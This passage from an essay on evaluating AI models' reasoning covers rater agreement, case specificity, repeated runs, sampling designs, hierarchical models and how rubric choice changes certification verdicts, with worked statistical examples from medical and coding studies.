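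The ICCs from Wong and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the hidden interaction could be. For the average of all 16 raters, the ICC was 0.411 on coherence and 0.815 on conciseness, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to about 0.04 and 0.22 for a single rater. These are consistency ICCs, so they are shares of the variance that remains after removing differences in rater severity. They count every difference between outputs that the raters agreed on, including any interaction. Once severity is added back, the interaction can be at most about 2% of the total variance for coherence and 15% for conciseness.

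So on coherence, the criterion closest to reasoning, raters saw almost no consistent difference between outputs. The outputs still differed in soundness, and unsound advice can read coherently. For example, a separate review found that DeepSeek V3 had recommended tuberculosis treatment based on a positive smear test alone, overlooking related bacteria that give the same result.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports similarly low figures for a rubric that includes logical consistency, medical accuracy and potential harm. Five clinicians graded 90 answers, 30 from each of three AI models, and the ICC for their average grade was 0.49. For the average of ten laypeople, it was 0.50. Because the lay panel was twice as large, its ICC for a single rater works out lower, at about 0.09, compared with about 0.16 for a single clinician.

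### Harder questions

Experts may agree less when the reasoning is more hypothetical. Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, asked six experts in medicine and pharmacy to grade 60 scenarios about HIV drugs from 1 to 5. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, had written the scenarios along with an answer and an explanation for each. The questions came in three types, with 20 of each:

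- Associational: is taking these two drugs together linked to a side effect?
- Interventional: if a patient on one drug starts the other, will the risk go up?
- Counterfactual: would a patient who had the side effect have avoided it without the second drug?

Prosperi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the raters rank the scenarios identically. W was 0.54 for associational questions, 0.46 for interventional ones and 0.33 for counterfactual ones. Six raters with unrelated rankings would average a W of about 0.17, so 0.33 is weaker agreement than it looks. The average rank correlation between two experts fell from roughly 0.45 for associational questions to 0.20 for counterfactual ones. The 95% intervals for W on these two types of question overlap (0.36 to 0.69 and 0.20 to 0.46), so the decline is plausible but not well established.

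The experts' comments on one scenario show some of what they disagreed about. A patient with a history of muscle disease is taking the HIV drug bictegravir, starts the cholesterol drug atorvastatin and develops muscle damage. The question was whether the patient would have avoided the damage without atorvastatin. The AI-written answer was no, because the two drugs don't interact. All but one of the experts scored it highly. One expert thought the answer deserved a low score because it ignored that atorvastatin can damage muscle by itself. Another complained that the question was too vague about the earlier muscle disease. The objection about atorvastatin seems right, so the majority grade was probably wrong.

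Specialists also disagree when they answer hard questions themselves. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, had pairs of oncologists answer 500 questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, before testing an AI system on them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Kappa was 0.69 for looking up a single record, 0.60 for piecing together events over time and 0.57 for applying clinical criteria across many documents. Some of the disagreement about an AI model's answer therefore comes from experts disagreeing about the correct answer.

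### Diagnoses and proofs with a marking key

Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) found far better agreement in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave six AI models 30 patient cases in both Polish and English. For each case, the models had to propose three diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose tests and a final diagnosis, and say whether the patient needed to be in hospital. Two physicians gave each of the 360 answers a score out of 24, using a key for each case that listed the acceptable diagnoses, relevant findings and necessary tests.

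The ICC for one rater was 0.972. Kappa was 0.931 for the final diagnosis and 0.980 for the hospital decision. The two physicians' totals still differed on 125 of the answers, usually by a point or two. A third physician settled the 18 largest disagreements, which ranged from 3 to 8 points. The study had only two raters, so it provides little evidence of how much physicians in general differ in how harshly they grade.

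Mathematical proofs should be even easier to grade, since a proof is either valid or not. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges who had competed at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About 10% of the proofs were each marked by two judges, and the two marks matched on 90.4% of those.

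Dekoninck and colleagues use the 90.4% agreement rate to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p of about 5%. Independence is a generous assumption, because most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked an error, and if an error is subtle enough for one judge to miss, the other is more likely to miss it too. When both miss it, they agree, so the true error rate could be higher.

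In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had five experts grade 435 proofs on the olympiad scale of 0 to 7. The experts used a marking scheme for each problem and first aligned their judgements in a calibration phase. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert graded, the grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. This is a lenient standard, because two unrelated grades would meet it 34% of the time if grades were spread evenly over the eight possible scores, and more often if they bunched together.

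### Reasoning traces and final answers

Many AI models write a long reasoning trace before their final answer. In *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), three raters agreed slightly less about the safety of traces than about the safety of answers. They scored 80 texts, a mix of traces and answers, from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk) on 20 safety principles. With scores of 4 and 5 counted as unsafe, the average kappa between two raters was 0.623 for traces and 0.683 for answers. Two raters gave exactly the same score 80.9% of the time for traces and 84.3% for answers. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to answers being shorter and less noisy, which is plausible, but with 80 texts and three raters it could also be due to chance.

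In *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), five people labelled the trace and the answer of 100 responses as safe or unsafe. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.61. This figure covers traces and answers together, so it doesn't show which were harder for people to label. Six automated evaluators matched the human labels 5 to 24 percentage points less often on traces than on answers. Some of that drop might come from the human labels, if people were also less sure about the traces.

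### Why the figures differ so much

Part of the spread comes from the choice of statistic. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small AI model, which is close to the 90.4% for proofs. But only 13.6% of the model's answers were correct, so raters could agree most of the time by marking nearly everything wrong. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.62. In the proof study, 43% of the proofs were correct. If the proofs with two judges had the same mix, the judges would agree on 51% of them by chance, and kappa would be about 0.80.

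High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about errors when an AI model is good and errors are rare. Suppose two raters each find serious errors in 5 of 100 answers, but only one answer is on both lists. They agree on 92% of the answers but disagree on 8 of the 9 that at least one of them flagged. Anyone planning to claim that serious errors are rare should therefore ask how often raters agree on which answers contain them.

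The ICC also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. In the diabetes study, it was 0.272 when the AI system's answers were pooled with the clinicians' answers, which scored much lower on average. For the AI system's answers alone, it was 0.154, so reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 22 raters instead of 11.

The poor result on accuracy is also mostly explained by range, because the answers differed little in accuracy. If the published standard deviations are for individual grades, as the whole-number medians suggest, they imply that raters and noise contributed a variance of about 0.70 on accuracy and 0.81 on empathy. The clinicians disagreed slightly less about accuracy than about empathy, but the variance between answers was only about 0.07 on accuracy, compared with 0.39 on empathy. The single-case diabetes pilot showed the same pattern. In the HIV study, scores also varied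 less on the counterfactual scenarios, which may account for some of the fall in agreement there.

Answers in the Polish–English study varied more than twice as widely in quality as those in the diabetes study, but this explains only part of the difference in ICC. If the diabetes answers had varied that much, their ICC would have risen only to about 0.67, compared with 0.97 in the Polish–English study. The rest of the gap reflects closer agreement among the Polish–English raters. A single clinician's overall grade in the diabetes study was typically off by about 18% of the width of the scale, compared with about 4% for a single rater in the Polish–English study.

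A likely reason is that the two physicians were checking specific items against a key, while the diabetes clinicians were forming overall impressions. But breaking a judgement into items doesn't always produce agreement. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians made 1,296 judgements about whether an AI model's answers met specific criteria. Kappa averaged 0.810, but on criteria about applying evidence it ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 for individual physicians. Those figures compare each physician with a reference based on the other two, with a fourth physician settling any ties, so agreement between two individuals could be lower. A criterion such as "applies the evidence appropriately" still requires judgement, even when it is graded only yes or no.

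The effect of training is harder to isolate. The two proof studies had a pilot or calibration phase and good agreement, but having reference solutions and a subject with right answers may also have helped. Guo and colleagues clarified two criteria, actionability and guideline adherence, for all raters during grading. Actionability tied for the highest ICC, but guideline adherence had the second lowest. Training also can't do much about oversights. Dekoninck and colleagues improved their instructions whenever a disagreement revealed an ambiguity, but most disagreements came from missed errors.

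Shared reference answers probably help more, because they settle in advance what counts as right. The infection control study had none, since good practice depends on local policies and diseases, and its raters agreed poorly on several criteria. No study here gave reference answers to some human raters and withheld them from others, but Ma and colleagues ran a similar test with an AI grader, OpenAI's o3. Its grades fell within a point of the experts' grades 49.5% of the time with no extra material, 65.3% with a reference solution and 72.8% with the marking scheme. The experts had used the same marking scheme, so some of the improvement may come from following the same instructions.

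A reference answer can also be wrong, or be only one of several good answers. A senior haematologist reviewed all 115 cases in which Moll and colleagues' AI system differed from the experts' agreed answer. In 11 cases the AI system was right and the reference was wrong, and in another 39 both answers were defensible. Raters who marked strictly against the reference answers would have agreed on all 50 and penalised the AI system for reasoning that a specialist accepted.

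## How well does reasoning on one case predict reasoning on the next?

A doctor's performance on one case is a poor predictor of performance on the next. Researchers discovered this in the 1970s while looking for a general skill of clinical reasoning. Groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced clinicians and students work with people trained to play patients. Participants either thought aloud or commented afterwards on a video of the session. Norman (2005) recounts in *Research in clinical reasoning* that everyone used much the same method. They thought of a few diagnoses within minutes and then gathered information to test them, but the experts thought of better diagnoses.

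Success on one problem hardly predicted success on another, with correlations typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Elstein (1978) called this pattern content specificity in *Medical Problem Solving*, and many researchers now call it case specificity. *Clinical Reasoning* describes it as the most reproducible result in the field and notes that performance is inconsistent even between problems with the same diagnosis.

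By the Spearman–Brown formula, ranking doctors with a reliability of 0.80 takes 36 cases if the correlation between scores on different cases is 0.1, 16 if it is 0.2, and 10 if it is 0.3.

As with agreement between raters, a low correlation between cases may only mean that the doctors differ little in overall skill. If every doctor solves 90% of cases and each fails on different ones, the correlation is about zero. Yet 36 cases would be enough to estimate one doctor's average with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/36), or 5 percentage points. The precision of an AI model's average grade likewise depends on the case term A, the variance of its own grades from case to case.

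### Tasks and occasions

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, found a similar pattern in schools and the military. The third column gives the share of variance that came from the interaction between person and task:

| Tasks | People | Person × task share | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on school science | 50 | 82% | 23 |
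| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 15 |
| California science test | 120 | 48% | 8 |
| Navy engine room | 26 | 60% | 17 |
| Marine Corps rifleman | 150 | 55% | 35 |

Raters contributed almost no error in any of the five, and Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained rater might be enough. Making the tasks more alike did not solve the problem. In one science exercise, students used batteries and bulbs to work out what was inside six sealed boxes. Although the puzzles were nearly identical, the largest source of error was that different students did well on different boxes, though this estimate also included random error.

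Raters matter more in everyday clinical work. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 Taiwanese doctors training in ear, nose and throat medicine. Differences specific to a single encounter accounted for 40.1% of the variation in ratings, the largest share, but rater severity and the interaction between rater and trainee together accounted for another 21.2%. Only one rater graded each encounter, so the 40.1% combines the effects of the patient, the trainee's performance that day and the rater's judgement. Chen and colleagues estimate that a dependability of 0.80 requires 30 observations spread over six raters, six kinds of clinical work and four settings.

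In 1997, Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel raised a similar problem with the school results. Students usually did each task only once, so if a student did badly, nobody could tell whether she was weak at that kind of task or would have done well a week later.

The 1993 report did include one small test of this, in which 26 students did two science tasks in May and again in October. The interaction between student and task accounted for 32% of the variance, and the interaction between student, task and occasion for 59%. Testing the students only in May would have combined these into a single task effect of 91%, about two-thirds of which depended on the occasion. The exact split is uncertain because there were so few students and tasks. But a 1999 reanalysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, supported the objection and concluded that both interactions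 contributed to the variability.

The objection leaves the number of tasks in the table largely unchanged, because adding tasks averages out both kinds of variation. But it does affect which other remedies work. Sorting tasks into similar groups and sampling from each group can reduce error from stable strengths and weaknesses, but not from luck on the day. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the error from luck. For the same number of attempts, new tasks therefore reduce error more than repeats do. With the variance components from the 26 students (0.63 for student × task and 1.16 for student × task × occasion), ten tasks done once give an error variance of 0.18, while five tasks done twice give 0.24.

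### Several questions about one case

Some of the inconsistency that appears to come from differences between cases arises between questions on the same case. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analysed three Canadian licensing examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each examination had about 35 written cases, with questions on key steps such as gathering data, diagnosis and treatment. The variance of the student-case interaction was only 0.0195, compared with 0.1106 for the student-question interaction. A student could therefore do well on one question about a case and badly on the next question about the same case.

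Norman and colleagues found that two or three questions per case gave the highest reliability for a fixed amount of testing time. The same trade-off can apply to expert raters' time. Suppose a rater takes six minutes to read a case and three minutes to grade each answer. In 450 minutes, she could grade 50 cases with one question each or 30 cases with three questions each. With the Canadian components, the error variance is (0.0195 + 0.1106)/50 = 0.0026 for the first plan and 0.0195/30 + 0.1106/90 = 0.0019 for the second. The second plan is more precise despite having fewer cases, because the rater spends less time reading and can grade more answers.

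The Canadian students answered each question separately. When a rater applies a 13-item rubric to a single piece of reasoning, one misread blood test can lower several of the grades at once, so grading one answer on 13 items is not equivalent to asking 13 questions.

### Repeated answers to the same case

For an AI model, a second answer to the same case corresponds to a second occasion. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates *prediction noise*, which comes from drawing a new answer to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. With only one answer per case, the two cannot be separated. Brennan (2022) analyses this problem for any facet with a single condition.

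If the AI model writes k answers to each case, the case term A becomes

A = A(case) + A(run)/k

where A(case) is the variance between cases in the model's long-run average grade, and A(run) is the variance between its answers to the same case.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much AI models' results on coding problems vary between problems and between runs of the same problem. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. An automatic judge passed or failed every program. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of problems. For the median model, about 74% of the variance in single results came from differences between problems and 26% from differences between runs. Compared with running each problem once, unlimited runs would have narrowed that model's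 confidence interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%.

Repeated answers to reasoning cases could well vary more than this, because an expert would notice if one of two chains of reasoning skipped a step, whereas two quite different programs count as identical if both pass. Zhou and colleagues also set randomness low, and they note that their results are specific to that setting.

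They derive the best number of runs per problem from the costs. In the notation above, it is

k = √( (A(run)/A(case)) × (cost of a new case / cost of another answer) )

When experts do the grading, each additional answer takes a lot of their time. Suppose a case takes an hour to write, and two experts each need 20 minutes to grade an answer. Writing a new case then takes 1.5 times as long as the two experts' combined time grading another answer. Using 0.34, the code study's median ratio of run variance to case variance, the formula gives k = 0.7, so one answer per case is best. If a case takes ten hours to write, k rises to 2.3, or about two answers per case.

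A pilot study should still collect repeats, because only they can separate the two parts. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough to estimate both parts reasonably well. With graded reasoning, the same raters should grade all the answers to a case. Otherwise, a difference between two answers might only reflect a difference between two raters. In an example of this design from *Skewed Score* (2025), two AI models each answer four open-ended questions 25 times, and every grader scores every answer. This design can also show whether a grader is unusually harsh on a particular question, but four questions would be far too few to estimate how much cases vary.

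### Do AI models have their own strong and weak cases?

Very few studies of open-ended answers estimate how much the cases that AI models handle well differ from one model to another. The infection control study in Hong Kong could have estimated this interaction between model and case, but its statistical analysis left it in the residual. The closest estimate comes from Anand, whose graders were AI models rather than experts.

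Anand compared 42 systems (14 AI models, each with three prompt configurations) on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. On a scale from 0 to 5, the variance between systems was 0.044 and the variance of the interaction between system and question was 0.286. If grading added no error, the correlation between systems' scores on two questions would be 0.044/(0.044 + 0.286), or 0.13, which is near the bottom of the range for doctors. Ranking the systems with a reliability of 0.80 would take 26 questions, even with raters who made no errors.

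Anand graded answers repeatedly but generally collected only one answer per case from each system, so some of the 0.286 reflects chance variation in the answers. More than half of the variance between systems came from the prompt configurations rather than the AI models. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the systems' share of the total variance fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. If AI models are similar in overall quality, ranking them on a few cases would mostly reflect which cases the organisers happened to choose.

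Anand also built a set of questions by keeping those on which systems' scores differed most. This raised the variance between systems to 0.456 and the interaction variance to 0.474. By the same calculation, five of these questions would be enough for a reliability of 0.80. This screening can help with a ranking claim, but it would undermine an average claim because it removes questions that every system answers well or every system answers badly, so the average no longer describes the original population of questions.

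Some widely used statistical models assume that cases rank the same in difficulty for every AI model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that the Rasch model predicts the log-odds of a correct answer by adding the AI model's overall performance to the easiness of the question. An AI model that is better overall therefore has a higher predicted chance of success on every question. To account for each AI model's particular strengths and weaknesses, LSIRM adds a term based on the distance between the AI model and the question in a shared space. An evaluator who used only the Rasch model could miss that the best AI model overall is the worst at drug interactions, for example.

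### Variants of one scenario

Writing new cases is expensive, so organisers may write a few and vary the details. For example, they could write 60 scenarios and make five variants of each by changing the patient's age or one test result, for a total of 300 cases. But an AI model that makes a reasoning error on one variant may repeat it on the other four, so the 300 grades carry less information than grades from 300 unrelated cases.

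The design effect measures the loss:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of variants in a family and ρ is the correlation between the case effects of two variants in the same family. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 300 cases provide as much information as 300/1.8, or about 167, independent cases.

The formula follows from splitting the case variance A into a part shared by the whole family, 0.2A, and a part specific to each variant, 0.8A. The study samples 60 families and 300 variants, so the error variance is 0.2A/60 + 0.8A/300, or A/167, the same as for 167 independent cases. If ρ were 0.5, the 300 cases would be equivalent to 100 independent ones, and if the variants were effectively identical, to 60. At ρ = 0.2, making 20 variants of each scenario, 1,200 in all, would raise the equivalent number only from 167 to 250, and adding more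 variants could not raise it past 300.

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the medical evidence doesn't show what value to expect. Doctors' inconsistency on problems with the same diagnosis suggests that variants can provide a fair amount of new information. But those problems may have differed in more than a name or an age, and small edits probably leave much of an AI model's reasoning unchanged. Organisers can estimate ρ from a pilot study by comparing how much grades vary between families and within them.

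Repeated answers to one case behave like answers to very similar variants. Zhou and colleagues had 495 results for each combination of AI model and prompt (99 problems run five times). The correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744, which gives a design effect of about 4, so the 495 results are worth about 124 independent ones. Treating them as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

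Variants of a case are still useful for testing whether the AI model's reasoning changes when it should, such as when a change in a patient's kidney function calls for a different drug. The analysis only has to record which cases are variants of the same case.

### Drawing cases from a written specification

A case specification describes the population the certificate covers and divides it into strata, or kinds of case. Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo (1998), in *On the Assessment of Science Achievement*, recommend handling variation between tasks by stratifying the domain, using more tasks, or both. They note that sampling from a domain is easiest when someone has already listed its contents, as the military does for job tasks, and it is harder for a broad school curriculum. The mathematics study in the table above started from California's curriculum goals, linked them to common classroom activities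 and turned a sample of those activities into tests.

In an invented example, a specification for diabetes care has three strata:

| Type of visit | Share of visits | AI model's true mean grade |
|---|---|---|
| Routine review | 60% | 4.6 |
| Change of medication | 30% | 4.0 |
| Possible complication | 10% | 3.0 |

The AI model's true average over all visits is 4.26. Suppose the variance between cases within each stratum is 0.40. Differences between strata add 0.25, so a simple random sample of 100 cases has a standard error of √(0.65/100), or 0.081, leaving rater error aside. If the organisers instead draw exactly 60, 30 and 10 cases at random from the three strata, differences between strata no longer contribute to the standard error, which falls to √(0.40/100), or 0.063. A simple random sample would need about 162 cases to match that.

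Stratifying would save nothing if the AI model did equally well on all three types of visit, and it never reduces the variation between repeated answers to the same case.

Ten cases are too few to say much about complications, so the organisers might want 30, with 35 from each of the other strata. They would then need to weight the results back to the shares in the specification. The unweighted average would be about 3.91, so with a pass mark of 4 the AI model would fail because of how the organisers had chosen the cases. The shares should come from data on actual use where possible, since a wrong specification produces a wrong average however carefully the organisers sample from it.

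### Statistical models for grouped cases

When cases belong to families and strata, the analysis should account for that structure. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents methods and software from the UK AI Security Institute for doing this. Its hierarchical statistical models can represent repeated answers within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. The models give each level its own variance and carry the uncertainty at every level through to the overall result.

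The models use partial pooling, which means that the estimate for each group borrows information from the others. In a simple version, a group's estimate is a weighted average of its own mean and the overall mean, and the weight on its own mean is

V(between groups) / (V(between groups) + V(within groups)/n)

where n is the number of cases in the group. Suppose four complication cases average 3.0 while the overall mean is 4.0, with variances of 0.25 between groups and 0.50 within them. The weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.125), or two-thirds, so the estimate for complications is 3.33. With 40 cases averaging 3.0, it would be 3.05.

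Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate their approach on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. They argue that ordinary standard errors for the two domains are misleadingly narrow, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval. An ordinary 95% interval for coding runs from about 44% to 50%, almost the same as their 44% to 49%.

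The more important difference is in the overall score. Averaging all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions. The hierarchical statistical model estimates overall performance at about midway between the two domains, with a much wider interval. Which figure is right for a certificate depends on the mix of real use. If 85% of use is reasoning, 78% is closer to what users will experience, and if use is evenly split, the midpoint is closer. Two domains are also too few to show much about how performance varies between domains in general, so that part of the result depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

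Partial pooling usually makes estimates for small groups more accurate on average, but it raised the complications estimate from 3.0 to 3.33 because the AI model did better on other cases, which is awkward for certification. If bad reasoning does the most harm in complications cases, the organisers should grade enough of them that the estimate depends mainly on those cases.

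## How much do the rubric and the pass mark change the verdict?

Another competent team would have chosen different cases and raters, and also a different rubric and pass mark. In the invented anaemia case, where the AI model recommended the right test for a false reason, two raters using the five-point rubric gave it a 1 and a 3. A second team might have preferred a checklist, with one point each for choosing the right test, linking the low iron to the gut, making no false statement and proposing nothing unsafe for this patient. The same answer would earn two points out of four. If that team gave the choice of test triple weight, the answer would earn four out of six.

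### Fixed and random rubrics

Like cases and raters, the rubric can be fixed or random. If the organisers treat it as fixed, the certificate claims only that the AI model's reasoning averages at least 4 under this rubric. That is reasonable if the rubric has some authority of its own, for example because a professional body has adopted it. Most users care whether the reasoning is good, though, and not how it scores against one particular document. For them the rubric is a sample from the rubrics that competent teams could have written, and the error variance gains a fourth term:

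Error variance = A/n_c + B/n_r + C/(n_c n_r) + D/n_b

Here D is the variance between rubrics in the AI model's long-run average grade, and n_b is the number of rubrics. (A full version would also include interactions, since a rubric may be strict only on some cases or in some raters' hands.)

A study with one rubric cannot estimate D, just as a study with one patient cannot estimate the variance between patients. If the rubric is lenient, every grade is a little too high, and this error can't be detected from the data. The usual standard error for such a study is calculated as if D were zero.

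Organisers can also narrow the range of rubrics they want to generalise to. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, treats writing tasks as random but claims to generalise only to timed tasks of the type used in one examination. A certificate could similarly cover the rubrics that teams of three diabetes specialists would write from the same one-page brief. A more detailed brief should make D smaller, but it also narrows the claim.

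### Evidence that rubrics change scores

The most direct measurement of the rubric's effect comes from computer code. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent read a software project and wrote a weighted checklist for each programming task. An AI judge then scored proposed solutions from 0 to 1 by the share of the checklist they satisfied. For each of 100 tasks, the agent wrote three checklists independently. The standard deviation of scores was 0.081 between checklists, compared with 0.020 when the judge repeated its work with the same checklist. Changing the checklist therefore produced about 16 times as much variance as rerunning the judge.

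One AI model wrote all three checklists from the same instructions, so two teams of experts with different training could well differ more. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) also found that rubrics written by the same model can lead to different verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 difficult test environments, the verdicts were mixed in 27.

These studies used a separate rubric for each task, which adds less error to an average than one rubric for all tasks would. If 100 tasks have independent rubrics, a standard deviation of 0.081 per task shrinks to about 0.008 in the overall average. The ordinary standard error already includes this variation, because it makes scores vary more from task to task. It doesn't include error that the rubrics share, such as from an author who is demanding on every task. With a single general rubric, it doesn't include any of the rubric effect.

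A rubric can also change what raters think they are measuring. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), AI models placed political actors on 21-point scales, first without definitions and then with a rubric. The rubric moved scores by an average of 1.79 points. One AI model rated Israel's Likud party +4 on liberal democracy when it took the term to mean holding elections, and −3 once the rubric included the conduct of power. The models agreed with one another more closely when they used the rubric, but this doesn't show that their scores became more accurate, since they may only have moved towards the rubric's interpretation.

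### A small study of rubric variance

Organisers can estimate D by having two or three teams write rubrics independently and then applying all of them to some of the cases. A rater who grades the same answer under two rubrics will probably remember the first grade, so it helps to rotate the rubrics:

| | Cases 1–10 | Cases 11–20 | Cases 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | Rubric X | Rubric Y | Rubric Z |
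| Raters 3 and 4 | Rubric Y | Rubric Z | Rubric X |
| Raters 5 and 6 | Rubric Z | Rubric X | Rubric Y |

Each case is graded under all three rubrics, and each rater uses all three, but no rater sees the same answer twice. Hard cases and severe raters therefore affect the three rubrics' average grades equally. The design requires 180 grades, which take 45 to 60 hours of expert time at 15 to 20 minutes each.

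Suppose the AI model averages 4.3, 4.1 and 3.7 under the three rubrics. With a pass mark of 4, it passes twice and fails once. The variance of the three averages is 0.093. If ordinary noise accounts for 0.010 of that, D is about 0.083. Suppose also that the main study is large enough that cases and raters contribute a standard error of 0.10. Including the choice of rubric raises the standard error to √(0.010 + 0.083), or 0.31. Using all three rubrics in the main study would reduce it to 0.19.

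Three rubrics give only a rough estimate of D. If rubric effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. With two rubrics, the upper limit is about 32 times the estimate. A pilot with two or three rubrics therefore can't rule out a large rubric effect, though it can reveal one.

The averages are also comparable only if a score of 4 means the same thing under each rubric. Gerek and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how different checklists rank solutions and ignoring the raw scores. For a claim about the average score, each team could set a pass mark for its own rubric, and the organisers could compare how far the AI model scores above or below each mark. A team with a demanding rubric may well set a lower mark.

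### Checklists and overall judgements

With a *holistic* rubric, raters make one overall judgement that covers all the criteria, while with an *analytic* or itemised rubric, they judge each criterion separately. An itemised rubric also needs a rule for combining the items. On a 13-item rubric scored from 1 to 3, an answer with twelve 3s and a 1 for safety averages 2.85, which looks excellent, but it fails if any unsafe step is disqualifying. The rule can also affect how much raters agree. In Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, human and AI raters tended to agree less under conservative rules, such as counting one essay as better than another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

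Itemised rubrics make it easier to see why an answer lost marks, but they can miss differences in quality that experts would notice. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three intended levels of quality. For some tasks, the lawyers scored each document on an expert-written checklist, and for others they chose the better of two documents. The ranking from their choices correlated with the intended order at 0.908 on average, compared with 0.150 for the ranking from checklist scores. Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for scoring.

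The two correlations exaggerate how much the two methods differ for individual judgements. The lawyers preferred the document of higher intended quality 67% of the time when choosing between two, and scored it higher 54% of the time when using the checklist (counting ties as half). About 17 lawyers judged each pair of quality levels. If their judgements are independent, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time when each lawyer is right 67% of the time, but only about 64% of the time when each is right 54% of the time.

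Length also explains much of the difference. The better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer in 300 pairs and had some of the lawyers return to judge them. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without it, the lawyers would have chosen correctly about 56% of the time, hardly better than with the checklist. This adjustment could go too far, because longer legal documents may be better if the extra length covers more exceptions.

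Still, two documents of different quality got the same score on individual checklist criteria about three-quarters of the time. Organisers can look for such ties in a pilot and add criteria that separate good from mediocre reasoning. Replacing the rubric with paired choices would help only with a ranking claim, since a choice between two answers doesn't show whether either is good enough.

### Human-written and AI-written rubrics

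Writing a rubric for every case is expensive, so organisers may be tempted to have an AI model do it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Seven AI models judged which answer was better. They matched the human preference 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time with human-written rubrics.

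One instruction was to work out the savings on "120000 for 30 year", with no interest rate given. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the missing rate, but the AI-written one rewarded a correct calculation, so the judge preferred an answer that used a made-up rate of 3%.

The size of the gap is specific to these deliberately difficult pairs, and newer AI models may write better rubrics. Human rubrics also have some advantage in predicting human preferences. Even so, the AI-written rubrics recovered at most 54% of the human criteria under a strict matching rule, so expert review seems necessary before one is used for certification.

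Two people wrote each human rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. The merged rubric is probably better than either version, but it doesn't show how much the two differed. Organisers who use this procedure should keep both original versions and grade some answers under each, so that they can estimate rubric variance with little extra work.

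### Major and minor errors

Two graders can use the same rubric and see the same error, yet give different grades because they disagree about how serious it is. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied this in a university course on mathematical proofs. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an AI grader based on o3-mini each graded 30 students' solutions to a five-part problem. When rating solution quality, the two human graders chose the same rubric category 87% of the time. The AI grader matched the graduate assistant 67% of the time and the undergraduate assistant 63%.

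The human graders mostly disagreed when one of them missed an error. The AI grader often found the same errors as the assistants but classed them as major when the assistants classed them as minor. It also penalised students for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. On the last part of the problem, the human graders agreed 93% of the time, while the AI grader matched each group only 33% of the time.

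The assistants knew course conventions that the written rubric didn't fully explain. Experts from one hospital may likewise agree because they share habits that clinicians elsewhere don't have. If the certificate is supposed to hold under a fixed rubric, that rubric has to include the training and examples used to teach raters how to apply it.

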